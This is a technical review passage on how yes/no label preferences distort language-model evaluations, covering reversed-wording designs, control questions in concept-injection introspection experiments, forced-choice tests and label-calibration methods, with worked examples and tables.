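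Because a preference decides the answer only when the evidence is weak, a small average lean may also mean only that the model had clear views on most of the dilemmas. Huang estimated each model's stance θ on each dilemma from numerical ratings, and fitted

$$p_{\pm} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta \pm m)/s}} .$$

Here $p_+$ is the chance of endorsing the better-outcome course when "yes" stands for it, and $p_-$ is the chance when "no" does. The offset $m$ is the pull of the word, and $s$ determines how gradually the answer changes with the stance. GPT-5.4 mini was near its tipping point, where θ is zero, on 17 of 18 dilemmas and still had an $m$ of only −0.03, which is good evidence that the word mattered little. Gemini 3 Flash was near its tipping point on only three. According to the fit, its average lean was small because its clear-cut stances masked a sizeable pull towards "no".

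All 23 configurations had at least one preference whose 95 percent interval excluded zero, and 20 still did after correcting for the number of comparisons. Those intervals are based on only 18 dilemmas, regardless of the number of trials.

Huang also removed the answer options and asked the models to state a decision in their own words. Two judge models from different families then classified the replies. Both found a clear decision in 97.5 percent of them, and their classifications of its direction always matched. The decisions correlated well with the numerical ratings (median 0.87), so most of these models had fairly stable judgments that a forced "yes" or "no" could distort.

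### Saying "no" or rejecting the claim

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, used questions about legal texts to test five models for acquiescence, the tendency of survey respondents to agree. A neutral version offered two options, such as "Valid" and "Void". Other versions asked whether a clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, or whether the model disagreed.

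The models showed no bias towards agreeing. Changing the English questions from neutral to yes/no wording raised the number of answers rejecting the first option by 31 to 203 percent. The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern. Braun concludes that the models favour the word "no" in English, whether it signals agreement or disagreement.

The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is the "disagree" version, where "no" means that the clause *is* valid. In four of the five models, "no" answers to it outnumbered the "Void" answers to the neutral version. But those two answers have opposite meanings. A perfectly consistent model that had mostly chosen "Valid" would also mostly answer "no" to "Do you disagree?", so a rise on this comparison doesn't indicate a preference for the word. The table converts Braun's English counts into the share of answers that reject the first option,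 whichever word expresses the rejection:

| Model | Neutral | "Is it valid?" | "Do you agree?" | "Do you disagree?" | Average "yes", last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 41% | 33% | 59% | 63% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 20% | 62% | 58% | 78% | 60% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 12% | 29% | 25% | 53% | 64% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 48% | 63% | 62% | 92% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 63% | 58% | 57% | 49% |

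Under "disagree", a model rejects the claim by answering "yes", so a preference for the word "no" would make rejections less common than under "agree". Rejections were more common under "disagree" in four models and about equally common in GPT-4o. Consistent answers would average 50 percent "yes" over the two wordings, and those four models averaged more than that. The counts fit a tendency to reject the stated claim better than a preference for "no". They also fit a preference for the first option in the neutral version, where Braun always put "Valid" first.

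Newer models provide better evidence of a lean towards "no". *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (Huang, Lu and Cai, 2026) tested eight models on up to 105 short stories in six languages, using paired questions such as "Was what Finn did wrong?" and "Was what Finn did right?" All 48 combinations of model and language leaned towards "no". The average lean is equivalent to answering "yes" about 39 percent of the time, whereas consistent answers would give 50 percent. Part of the lean may reflect the models' judgment of the stories, since an ordinary act can be neither wrong nor especially right.

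When the options were full statements, such as "I oppose what Elsa did" and "I support what Elsa did", the models slightly favoured whichever came second. They also favoured the statement that repeated the question's term, so "Do you oppose...?" drew them towards "I oppose". Swapping the order of the options balances out the preference for position, but only reversing the question, to "Do you support...?", balances out the preference for the repeated word.

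### FLIPACT's reversed wordings

In FLIPACT, the set of questions about using tools on objects, most models gave cautious answers when asked whether using a tool was wise. With that wording, caution and a preference for "no" both lead to the answer "no". Dong and colleagues therefore also asked 16 of the models three reversed questions: whether using the tool would be unwise, whether the person should avoid it, and whether it was a mistake. Answering "no" to these questions means that the person should go ahead.

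They recoded every answer as for or against using the tool and fitted the crossing point τ again. Caution about tools raises τ under both kinds of wording, while a preference for "no" raises it under "wise" and lowers it under the reversed questions:

$$\tau_{\text{wise}} = \tau_d + b, \qquad \tau_{\text{reversed}} = \tau_d - b .$$

Half the sum of the two gives $\tau_d$, the threshold on the evidence, and half the difference gives $b$, the preference for "no". Some examples, with the reversed column worked out from the published values:

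| Model | τ, "wise" | τ, reversed | Threshold $\tau_d$ | Preference for "no", $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | +3.57 | −4.41 | −0.42 | +3.99 |
| GLM-4 32B | +2.56 | −4.28 | −0.86 | +3.42 |
| Qwen3 14B | +2.62 | +1.46 | +2.04 | +0.58 |
| Gemma 2 27B | +2.50 | +3.10 | +2.80 | −0.30 |
| phi-4 | +1.45 | +2.93 | +2.19 | −0.74 |

Four of the 16 models, GLM-4 32B and three sizes of Qwen3.5, had a $b$ between +3 and +4 and a threshold within one unit of zero. They answered "no" most of the time to both the original and the reversed questions, so their apparent caution was a preference for that answer. The other twelve still had a positive threshold. Gemma 2 27B, for example, mostly answered "no" to "wise" and "yes" to the reversed questions, so its advice was the same under both wordings.

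The sizes of these estimates are less certain than their signs. Values beyond ±3 lie outside the range of the evidence scale, and the reversed questions gave unusable fits for some of the twelve. The preference $b$ also combines a preference for the word "no" with a tendency to disagree with the question, which the letter design separates. As a check, Dong and colleagues applied the method to JEV, which returns a probability instead of an answer word. Its $b$ was −0.20, with an error of 0.24, so the method did not produce a false preference.

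The reversed wordings also change the interpretation of the distillation experiment, in which training shifted four models' criteria towards using tools. Most of that shift changed sign under the reversed questions, so on FLIPACT the training had mainly made the models readier to say "yes". But on two benchmarks without yes/no answers, the distilled versions of Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 12B moved further towards acting than versions trained only to say "yes" more often, so distillation had also changed something besides their readiness to say "yes". For Qwen3 8B, the "yes" training alone produced half to three quarters of the distilled version's shift on these benchmarks.

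### Whether the reversed question is really the opposite

All these designs depend on the assumption that a consistent respondent would reverse the answer when the question is reversed. But pairs such as "approve" and "oppose", or "wise" and "a mistake", are not exact opposites. If both terms can apply, or neither can, the same answer to both questions can be correct.

Adding "not" is the riskiest way to reverse a question, as the probability-words benchmark showed with "Does it not follow...?". Huang and colleagues had a model judge what each whole reply asserted, then compared that judgment with the reply's opening word. The two disagreed in 3.3 percent of replies to plain questions and 31.3 percent of replies to negative ones. In English, a "yes" to "Don't you think...?" almost always came with a sentence affirming the positive claim, but a "yes" to "Do you not agree...?" or "Do you not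 oppose...?" did so only 22 percent of the time. Scoring the first word alone would therefore record a change of position when the model had only used "yes" differently.

A safer reversal names the alternative in a case with only two possibilities. In *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, Imel and Qi (2026) built 24 small worlds of this kind, such as one where a token is either red or blue. Three small open models gave the probability of each statement in separate prompts, and the two probabilities should sum to one. Imel and Qi also paraphrased each statement to measure how much of any discrepancy was ordinary sensitivity to wording. Reversal produced a discrepancy two to ten times as large as the effect of a paraphrase. On other claims, taken from a simulated network of agents, Qwen3 4B's paired probabilities summed to 1.18 on average. It assigned too high a probability to whichever claim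 was in the prompt, even though it answered with a number rather than "yes".

Adding paraphrases gives a family of wordings, some with the same meaning as the original question and some with the opposite. One awkward word may keep a single reversed question from being an exact opposite, but several reversals with different words are less likely to share the flaw. FLIPACT included five rewordings that kept the meaning, such as asking whether the tool was "appropriate". These moved τ by less than one unit in the median model, while the reversed questions moved it by 6 to 8 units in the four models that favoured "no". The lack of a middle ground is unlikely to explain the larger shift, because many of the questions describe a tool that plainly makes things worse.

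How an evaluator scores related questions also matters. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) uses 350 families of logic questions, each with a base question and four reformulations that people checked for meaning and natural phrasing. A family counts as consistent only if the model gets all five questions right. A model that always says "yes" fails every family, but a model that gets each question right 90 percent of the time, with independent errors, also fails 41 percent of them. Separate scores for the reversed and unreversed versions would distinguish these two kinds of failure.

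Rewording the questions made the biggest difference to Luna's verdict lean. Huang replaced the approve/oppose pairs with questions about two opposite courses of action, each of which the model could endorse with a "yes". Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 kept their lean towards the word "no", which grew to −0.85 and −0.58. Luna's verdict lean fell from +0.42 to +0.13 with the letters A and B, and its interval now included zero. It fell by similar amounts with numerals and with plus and minus signs, while a word preference of −0.29 appeared where there had been almost none. Changing only the labels had left the +0.42 largely intact because every set of labels came with the same two verbs. Much of the lean therefore seems to depend on how Luna handles "approve" and "oppose", so it is weak evidence of a general preference for agreeing.

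## When the experiment itself pushes a model towards "yes"

Researchers can correct for a label preference by measuring it on items that carry no evidence and subtracting it. This works only if the preference is the same on those items as in the test. If the experiment itself makes "yes" more likely, subtracting the model's usual preference doesn't remove that increase, which can look like discrimination.

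Suppose an experimental treatment raises the log-odds of "yes" by $s$ on any question, and by a further $d$ when the question is whether the model noticed the treatment. A *control question* has a known answer that the treatment doesn't change, so its log-odds rise by $s$ alone. Write $\Delta$ for the log-odds with the treatment minus the log-odds without it. Then

$$\Delta_{\text{test}} = s + d, \qquad \Delta_{\text{control}} = s, \qquad d = \Delta_{\text{test}} - \Delta_{\text{control}} .$$

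The usual preference $b$ cancels within each $\Delta$, and the push cancels when one $\Delta$ is subtracted from the other. The push cancels fully only if it is equally strong on both questions, so the result depends on the choice of control.

### Adding a concept to a model's internal state

This problem has been central to research on introspection, the ability of a model to report on its own internal states. Each layer of a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded the activations of Anthropic's Claude models as they processed a request such as "Tell me about bread", then subtracted the average activations for the same request about other words to get a pattern specific to bread. Researchers can add this pattern to the activations while the model reads something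 unrelated, a form of activation steering called *concept injection*. The text stays the same, so it provides no evidence of whether an injection took place.

Lindsey told the models that a researcher might inject "thoughts" and asked whether they detected one. A trial counted as a success if the model said yes before writing the concept word and identified the concept correctly. With the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 percent of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one.

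Those 100 trials measure the preference for "yes" without the injection, so they can't show whether the injection itself makes the model more likely to say "yes". Lindsey therefore injected the same patterns while Opus 4.1 answered unrelated questions to which it normally says "no". The share of "yes" answers did not rise.

### The same shift on an absurd question

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, got a different result with Llama 3.1 8B. They injected a concept at the tokens of a short sentence, such as "The door opens slowly", and asked the model for a YES or NO answer on whether it had detected an injected thought there. They ran 4,000 trials, one for each combination of ten concepts, ten sentences, eight layers and five injection strengths.

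Without an injection, the log-odds of "yes" averaged −3.96, a probability of about 2 percent. The team subtracted this baseline and scored the model on whether the adjusted log-odds were above zero. For the strongest injections into the first layer, adjusted accuracy was 97.3 percent, compared with a chance level of 50 percent.

The adjusted accuracy of 97.3 percent measures how reliably the injection raised the log-odds of "yes", not how often the model answered "yes". The log-odds rose by 3.19 on average, from −3.96 to −0.77, so "no" was still the more likely answer on a typical trial. A push towards "yes" that had nothing to do with the question would raise the log-odds just as reliably.

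The team then made the same injections while asking questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" At the same layer and strength, the log-odds of "yes" rose by 3.22. The table shows the average shifts for five of the layers:

| Layer | Shift on the test question | Shift on the control questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.65 | +1.66 | −0.01 |
| 4 | +0.49 | +0.50 | −0.01 |
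| 8 | −0.13 | −0.12 | −0.01 |
| 16 | −0.38 | −0.37 | −0.01 |
| 30 | −0.41 | −0.39 | −0.02 |

Over all 40 combinations of layer and strength, the difference averaged −0.01 ± 0.03, and the two shifts correlated at 0.999. $d$ is therefore about zero, so the yes/no answers give no evidence that this model detects injections. The match is surprisingly close, because in other models injection has affected some "no" questions far more than others.

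### One correlation, two readings

*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, a follow-up by Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), reports this result in two incompatible ways. The main text gives the correlation of 0.999, describes −0.006 ± 0.033 as the average difference between the two shifts, and concludes that a general push towards "yes" explains the apparent detection. An appendix gives the same correlation but describes the −0.006 figure as the average shift for the control question alone. It concludes that the control hardly moved, so the "yes" answers reflect real sensitivity to the injection.

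The numbers support the main text. The earlier paper has almost the same figure, −0.01 ± 0.03, and defines it as the difference. Its control shifts ranged from about −0.4 to more than +3, so a spread of 0.033 is far too small to describe them. The appendix describes a different set of layers and strengths, but its figures match the main text's to the last digit, so the appendix figures probably come from the main experiment.

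The size of the difference between the two shifts matters, and the correlation doesn't measure it. The correlation shows only whether the shifts rise and fall together. If the control had moved a hundredth as far as the test question, but always in step with it, the correlation would still be close to 1.

### Matching the control to the test

A control question that is too easy may hide a push towards "yes". Suppose an injection adds 3 to the log-odds of "yes" on every question. If a question starts at log-odds of −10, the probability of "yes" rises from 0.005 to 0.09 percent, and an evaluator who only counts answers will miss the change. If it starts at −1, the probability rises from 27 to 88 percent. The model should therefore start out about as uncertain on the control question as on the test question, or the evaluator should compare log-odds instead of answers.

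Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, graded their control questions by uncertainty. They injected concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder 32B only while it processed an earlier exchange, then stopped and asked whether it had detected an injected thought. With a plain prompt, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2 to 0.3 percent. With a document explaining how a model might have access to its earlier states, it rose from 0.8 to 39.9 percent. These are the largest average shifts under the same description of the injection:

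| Question | Example | Largest shift, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Test question | Do you detect an injected thought? | 39.1 |
| Plain "no" or "yes" | Is Australia larger than Asia? | under 0.2 |
| No clear answer | Does pineapple belong on pizza? | 8.0 |
| Common misconceptions | Do snakes have eyelids? | 25.8 |

The plain questions are weak evidence against a uniform push towards "yes". The rise from 0.8 to 39.9 percent is about 4.4 in log-odds, and the same push would raise the probability of "yes" on a question from 0.001 percent to only 0.08 percent. The questions without a clear answer are a better test, because a push of 4.4 would take an undecided model from 50 percent to almost 99 percent. They moved by at most 8 percentage points, which is good evidence against a uniform push of that size. This assumes that the model was undecided on each question, rather than sure of "yes" on some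 and "no" on others.

Answers to the questions about misconceptions shifted more than answers to the test question under several prompts, though not with the explanatory document. A single control would have missed this variation, so it is safer to use several that start at different levels of certainty. Some should have "yes" as the right answer, because a general loss of confidence can lower the probability of "yes" on those questions, while a push towards "yes" can't.

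Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also replaced the concept patterns with random noise of the same size. The noise raised "yes" on the test question by 0.24 points on average, compared with 21.1 for the concepts, so not just any disturbance of that size produces the effect. But the concept patterns themselves could still push the model towards "yes", so the control questions are still needed.

In one experiment, the team injected a pattern derived from a model that fine-tuning had caused to misbehave broadly. The injection shifted the test question by 2.0 points on average and the control questions, which had no clear answer, by 16.6, so the team did not interpret the result as detection.

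The format of the control also matters. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested two much larger open models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. Averaged over injection strengths, Qwen claimed to detect an injection in up to 53.9 percent of coherent replies, depending on the layer, and Llama in up to 31.7 percent. Neither model claimed to detect one in the trials without an injection (30 for Qwen, 50 for Llama).

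The team asked 20 blunt control questions, and injection barely changed the answers to most of them. Under injection, Qwen answered "yes" to the question about breathing underwater 0.4 percent of the time. Injection had a much larger effect on questions with the same introduction as the test, which said that the researcher would do something on half the trials. At one layer and strength, Qwen claimed to feel hands in 29 percent of coherent replies and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16.3 percent. Qwen claimed an injected thought more often than it made either of these claims in the layers where the team compared them, so a push towards "yes" doesn't seem to explain all of its claims of injected thoughts. But the push would have looked negligible if the team had asked only the blunt questions.

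Even the length of the prompt can affect how often a model answers "yes". Lederman and Mahowald also injected concepts into Qwen while asking whether *another* model had received an injection. At many layers, Qwen answered "yes" about as often as when the question was about itself. At some early layers it did so much less often, and in an earlier version of the paper they took this as evidence that Qwen had direct access to its own state. But the question about the other model came in a longer prompt. When they put the question about Qwen itself in a similarly long prompt, the rate of "yes" fell there too, and they lost confidence in their interpretation. When they put the question about the other model in a short prompt, the rate of "yes" rose substantially, though it often remained below the rate for the question about Qwen itself.

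Finally, the injection must not change the right answer to the control question. Lindsey also asked Opus 4.1, without mentioning injections, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" Injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20 to 42 percent of 50 trials, but only two replies showed any sign that the model was aware of the injected concept. The rise might be a general push towards "yes" on a question the model was unsure about. It might also be detection, since "yes" is arguably correct under injection, so the question can't serve as a control.

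### Looking for the push inside the model

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 27B. The base model claimed to detect an injection in 42.3 percent of trials without one and, at every strength but the highest, in 39.5 to 41.7 percent of trials with one. Its J at those strengths was therefore about zero, which shows, even without a control question, that its "yes" answers carried no information. The tuned model detected some of the injections and never claimed to detect one when there was none.

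The team tested whether the model reports detecting some concepts simply because their patterns point in a "yes" direction. They took pairs of concepts that the model often detected, subtracted one pattern from the other, and injected both the difference and its exact opposite. In 23.3 percent of pairs, both versions led the model to claim detection. A single direction can't explain those pairs, because two opposite patterns can't both point towards "yes". But the result could occur if any disturbance pushed the model towards "yes", with larger disturbances pushing harder, so control questions are still needed alongside this test.

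Removing the internal direction associated with refusals raised detection at one injection strength from 10.8 to 63.8 percent and false claims from 0 to 7.3 percent. The model may have become better at detecting injections, or it may only have needed less evidence to claim one. If the true rate of false claims before the removal was about 0.1 percent, which could easily show up as zero in a small sample, d' did not change.

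### Asking where instead of whether

Researchers can avoid the push towards "yes" with a forced choice, in which they make the injection in one of several places and ask the model which one. If the places are numbered 1 to 10, raising the log-odds of "yes" doesn't change which number has the highest probability.

Hahami and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B ten sentences in a fixed order, injected a concept into one sentence at a time, and had the model identify which one. If the model always answered "7", whether from habit or because the injected concept pushed it towards that number, it would be right one time in ten. Its accuracy reached 88 percent. In a second task, two sentences received injections of different strengths, such as 7 and 3, and the model had to name the one with the stronger injection. The team also tested each pair with the strengths swapped, so always choosing the same sentence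 would give 50 percent accuracy. The model reached 83 percent. On both tasks, accuracy was highest with injections into early layers and no better than chance with injections into late layers.

The model therefore had usable information about the injections, even though its yes/no answers showed no detection. But the forced-choice test requires different information from the yes/no question. In the ten-sentence task, the prompt supplied the opening of the answer, "Yes, I detect an injected thought", and the model only had to add the number of the sentence. It could do this well even if it couldn't tell an injected text from an untouched one.

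The figures of 88 and 83 percent are the best results from many combinations of layer and strength. In the follow-up paper, Hahami and colleagues also give averages over all the combinations they tried. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 16.8 percent on finding the sentence, where guessing gives 10, and 44.1 percent on comparing strengths, where guessing gives 50. These averages understate what the model can do under good conditions, because they include late layers, where the signal has little chance to reach the answer, but they do show that those conditions are narrow.

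The chance level also matters for judging improvements. Training on the sentence-finding task raised a one-billion-parameter Llama model's score on that task from 9.6 to 60.6 percent. The best training method raised its score on comparing strengths from 30.2 to 52.2 percent. Hahami and colleagues count this as generalisation to a new task, but 52.2 percent is barely above guessing.

### When "none" is one of the options

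Adding a "none" option lets a forced-choice test ask both whether and where, but it also brings back the choice of a threshold. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, showed models ten labelled tokens and either injected a concept at one of them or did nothing. The model had to give the label of the altered token or answer "none". These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

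| Labels | Correct position, with an injection | Correct "none", without one |
|---|---|---|
| Digits in order | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| Digits shuffled | 35.7% | 13.3% |
| Letters in order | 45.8% | 96.7% |
| Letters shuffled | 30.1% | 76.7% |
| Words in order | 55.5% | 93.3% |
| Words shuffled | 27.2% | 26.7% |

With shuffled digits, the model named a position in about 87 percent of the trials with no injection. When there was an injection, it named the correct position 35.7 percent of the time, compared with the 10 percent expected from guessing among the ten positions. The model therefore had information about where an injection was, even under a prompt that made it very likely to report one that did not exist.

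Letters in order gave far fewer false reports than digits in order, but also fewer correct positions. The model may have been no worse at finding the altered token and just more inclined to answer "none". That answer counts as an error whenever there was an injection, so a stronger preference for it raises the scores in the second column and lowers those in the first. Reporting how often the model answered "none" on injected trials, and how accurate it was on the rest, would separate this preference from its ability to find the token. The team also chose concepts that the models had located well in earlier trials, so a random set would probably give lower scores. The figures for "none" come from only 30 sets of tokens.

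Zou and colleagues found that one group of attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another, mainly affected whether the model reported an injection, while another group mainly affected which position it named. They then combined the first group's output from an injection at one position with the second group's output from an injection at a different position. Llama named the position from the second group's output in 37.8 percent of trials and the position from the first group's in 3.2 percent. A model's accuracy in locating injections is therefore not enough to validate its answers about whether one occurred.

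Forced choice can also test whether a model identifies the injected concept. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues listed nine concepts in shuffled order and read the model's choice from a layer just before the output. With the explanatory document, "programming" got 99.7 percent of the probability when it was the injected concept, but also about 36 percent when it wasn't. "Death" got 5.9 percent when it was the injected concept and about 11 percent when it wasn't. The model clearly had information about some concepts, which a push towards "yes" can't explain, but the high figure for "programming" partly reflects a preference for that answer.

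An open-ended question about the concept is even more susceptible to such preferences. In Lederman and Mahowald's tests of Qwen, "apple" made up 74.8 percent of the wrong concepts named in answers that reported an injection.

### Anything unusual, or an injection

A model could pass all these controls by detecting something unusual, without identifying that its activations had been altered. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) tested this by adding trials with no injection in which the prompt stated that the model was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B both detected real injections and made very few false claims on ordinary trials. But when the only choices were an injection or nothing, they often classified the obsession prompt as an injection.

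Singh and colleagues then offered a third option, that someone had manipulated the text. The models still couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of manipulation apart. Llama mostly chose "injection", and Qwen strongly favoured "no intervention", whichever had happened. These preferences could hide a weak ability to distinguish the cases, which makes the failure harder to interpret. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues add that a manipulated prompt changes the activations too, so a model that confuses the two may have detected the change without identifying its source.

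## What correcting a label preference can show

If a label preference adds the same amount to the log-odds of every item, an evaluator can estimate that amount, subtract it and reclassify the items using the corrected probabilities. This correction, called *label calibration*, can greatly improve a classifier without any training, and the size of the improvement shows how much the preference was reducing performance.

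### Dividing out the preference

The evaluator first estimates $\hat p(y)$, the probability the model gives each label when the item provides no evidence. Each label's probability on a real item is then divided by this estimate, and the largest ratio decides the answer:

$$\hat y(x) = \arg\max_{y}\; \frac{p(y \mid x, C)}{\hat p(y)} .$$

In their work on GPT-3, Zhao and colleagues got the estimate by putting "N/A" where the item should be. After two solved film reviews, one negative and one positive, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8 percent probability of being positive. Suppose it then gives a real review 0.58 for "positive" and 0.42 for "negative":

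| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Review | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| "N/A" | 0.618 | 0.382 |
| Ratio | 0.94 | 1.10 |
| Ratio, rescaled to sum to 1 | 0.46 | 0.54 |

The answer changes from "positive" to "negative". In log-odds, the review scored 0.32 and "N/A" scored 0.48, so the corrected value is −0.16.

Some methods subtract $\hat p(y)$ instead of dividing by it. With two probabilities that sum to one, the answer is the same either way. It is "positive" exactly when the item's probability of "positive" is above 0.618, so both corrections only move the threshold from 0.5 to 0.618.

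### Why the ranking can't change

Write $\hat b$ for the estimated preference in log-odds. The corrected log-odds are $L'(x) = L(x) - \hat b$, and for any two items

$$L'(x_1) - L'(x_2) = L(x_1) - L(x_2) .$$

Correcting a label preference keeps the items in the same order, so the ROC curve and the AUC do not change. The correction only selects a different point on the curve.

A fixed correction can't create discrimination. If the log-odds have the same distribution for both true labels, the hit rate H equals the false-alarm rate F at every threshold, and balanced accuracy, $\tfrac12(H + 1 - F)$, is one half. If the corrected answers score above 50 percent on a balanced test by more than luck would explain, the original log-odds must already have separated the two classes.

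When a test has more items of one label than the other, a rise in accuracy after correction doesn't show that the model can tell the items apart. Suppose 80 percent of the items are "no" and a model always answers "yes". A correction that makes it always answer "no" raises accuracy from 20 to 80 percent.

Bhatt and Ivanova used balanced tests, so their gains do show hidden discrimination. These are the accuracies of Llama 3.1 8B on four sets of yes/no questions, before and after their correction:

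| Questions about | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 74.2% → 86.6% | 78.8% → 84.6% |
| Short stories (bAbI) | 59.0% → 87.9% | 86.6% → 88.7% |
| Properties of things (COMPS) | 79.0% → 87.0% | 86.3% → 86.3% |
| Everyday situations (EWoK) | 65.9% → 72.5% | 75.0% → 75.5% |

Correction cut the tuned model's average lead over the base model from 12 points to less than half a point. On these questions, instruction tuning seems mostly to have improved the threshold, while the base model could already tell right answers from wrong ones almost as well as the tuned model.

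A correction that hardly changes accuracy is informative too. On the four-choice questions from MMLU, the same method changed both models' accuracy by less than one point in every subject. Their errors there need an explanation other than label preference, such as missing knowledge.

### Where the estimate comes from

The methods differ mainly in what the model reads while the evaluator estimates its preference. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, simply averaged the model's output over the test items:

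$$\hat p(y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p(y \mid x_i, C) .$$

About ten unlabelled items were enough for good results. The main alternatives are:

| Method | What the model reads | True labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual calibration (Zhao and colleagues) | "N/A", an empty string and a mask placeholder | None |
| Domain-context calibration (Fei and colleagues) | 20 strings of random words from the test texts | None |
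| Batch calibration (Zhou and colleagues) | The test items | None |
| Leave-one-out calibration (Reif and Schwartz) | The solved examples in the prompt | Those of the examples |
| RBCorr (Bhatt and Ivanova) | About 100 held-out items, equally many per label | About 100 |

Reif and Schwartz couldn't simply ask the model to classify the solved examples, because it could copy the answers from the prompt. They removed one example at a time and had the model classify it using the others. They then averaged the probabilities within each true label before averaging across labels:

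$$\hat p(y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\ell}\frac{1}{k_\ell}\sum_{i:\,y_i=\ell} p(y \mid x_i, C_{-i}) .$$

Here $k_\ell$ is the number of examples with true label $\ell$, and $C_{-i}$ is the prompt without example $i$. With 8 or 16 examples, this method improved the Llama-2 models more than using "N/A" or random words did. It also reduced their label preference more, as measured by BiasScore and the spread of per-label accuracy, though that spread was still considerable.

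RBCorr averages log-probabilities instead of probabilities and subtracts the averages. Bhatt and Ivanova also tested whether an estimate of the preference from one setting works in another. They counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80 percent of both the accuracy gain and the bias reduction. Only 22 percent of transfers between datasets succeeded, and only 10 percent of transfers between models or between prompts did. An evaluator who rewords the prompt should therefore estimate the preference again.

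### Inputs that are not neutral

Correcting with "N/A" can greatly improve accuracy. With no examples in the prompt, the largest version of GPT-3 sorted texts into 14 topics with 22.0 percent accuracy before correction and 59.7 percent after. On a set of news articles, Zhao and colleagues found that this correction did almost as well as the best one they could fit using the true labels.

The choice of empty input affects how much correction helps. On film reviews, with one example in the prompt, average accuracy was 66.5 percent without correction. Correction raised it to 69.1 percent when the empty input was "the", 74.2 percent with "N/A" and 79.4 percent with "the man". If none of these inputs carried any evidence for a label, they should all have given similar estimates of the model's label preference.

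Fei and colleagues found that correcting GPT-J with "N/A" pushed it towards "positive" on sentiment tasks. This would happen if the model read "N/A" as slightly negative, since the correction would then offset a negative lean that real reviews don't produce.

"N/A" also contains none of the vocabulary of the texts being classified. On three sets of tweets, about hate, irony and offensive language, GPT-J's average F1 was 56.0 without examples in the prompt. Correcting with "N/A" lowered it to 30.9, roughly what a classifier that always gives the same label scores on a balanced two-label test. Correcting with random words from the tweets raised it to 65.9, because those words shared the vocabulary that had been pushing the model towards one label.

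Random words fail on other tasks. In QNLI, a model has to judge whether a sentence answers a question. Zhou and colleagues point out that an "N/A" question followed by an "N/A" answer looks like a match, so the model leans towards saying that it is one. They suspect that random words create accidental connections of a similar kind. Their results for two sizes of Google's PaLM 2, with one example per label, were:

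| | Uncorrected | "N/A" | Random words | Batch mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S, QNLI | 81.2% | 56.9% | 65.6% | 82.5% |
| PaLM 2-L, QNLI | 64.7% | 69.7% | 69.0% | 87.9% |
| PaLM 2-S, mean of 13 tasks | 66.2% | 62.4% | 65.0% | 74.4% |
| PaLM 2-L, mean of 13 tasks | 75.2% | 77.8% | 76.9% | 81.1% |

Before correction, the larger model scored much lower on QNLI than the smaller one. Correcting with the batch mean reversed that order, so the larger model's poor score came mostly from its threshold.

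A bad estimate can also create a preference that wasn't there. On MMLU's humanities questions, correcting with "N/A" raised Llama 3.1 8B's bias from 0.125 to 0.534 and lowered its accuracy by 10 points. On Bhatt and Ivanova's bias measure, used here, 0.75 would mean giving the same letter every time. Instruction-tuned models may be especially prone to this. Reif and Schwartz found that correcting with "N/A" made these models' label preference substantially worse, and suggest that the models rarely see placeholders or nonsense during tuning.

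Spreading answers evenly across labels doesn't guarantee the best accuracy. On SNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the "N/A" correction raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 11.7 points but hardly reduced its bias. RBCorr removed two thirds of the bias but raised accuracy by only 5.4 points.

### When one label really is more common

A batch mean treats any lean in the model's average output as a preference, including a lean that correctly reflects the items. Suppose the evidence adds δ to the log-odds on "yes" items and subtracts δ on "no" items, on average. If the base rate of "yes" is π, the batch mean of the log-odds is

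$$b + \pi\delta - (1-\pi)\delta = b + (2\pi - 1)\,\delta .$$

On a balanced batch this equals $b$, as intended. If 80 percent of the items are "yes", it equals $b + 0.6\delta$, and subtracting it makes every item look less like a "yes" than it should. The error grows with $\delta$, so it is larger for a model that discriminates well.

Suppose the correct answer is "yes" for 80 of 100 items. A model gives "yes" a probability of 0.90 on 60 of those items, 0.65 on the other 20, and 0.10 on the "no" items, so all its answers are right. The average probability of "yes" is 0.69, so batch calibration turns the 20 answers at 0.65 into "no", and accuracy falls to 80 percent. On a balanced batch with the same mix of "yes" items, the average would be 0.47 and every answer would stay right.

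In Zhou and colleagues' tests, correcting by the batch mean lowered PaLM 2-L's accuracy by about three points on each of two paraphrase datasets. An uneven mix of labels could cause such a drop, though they didn't test this. For evaluators who have some labelled items, they suggest multiplying the correction by a strength γ, chosen to give the best accuracy on those items. For PaLM 2-S, this raised average accuracy from 74.3 to 75.3 percent, and accuracy on one small entailment dataset from 75.0 to 83.9 percent. With two labels, γ only changes how far the threshold moves, so the ranking of items stays the same.

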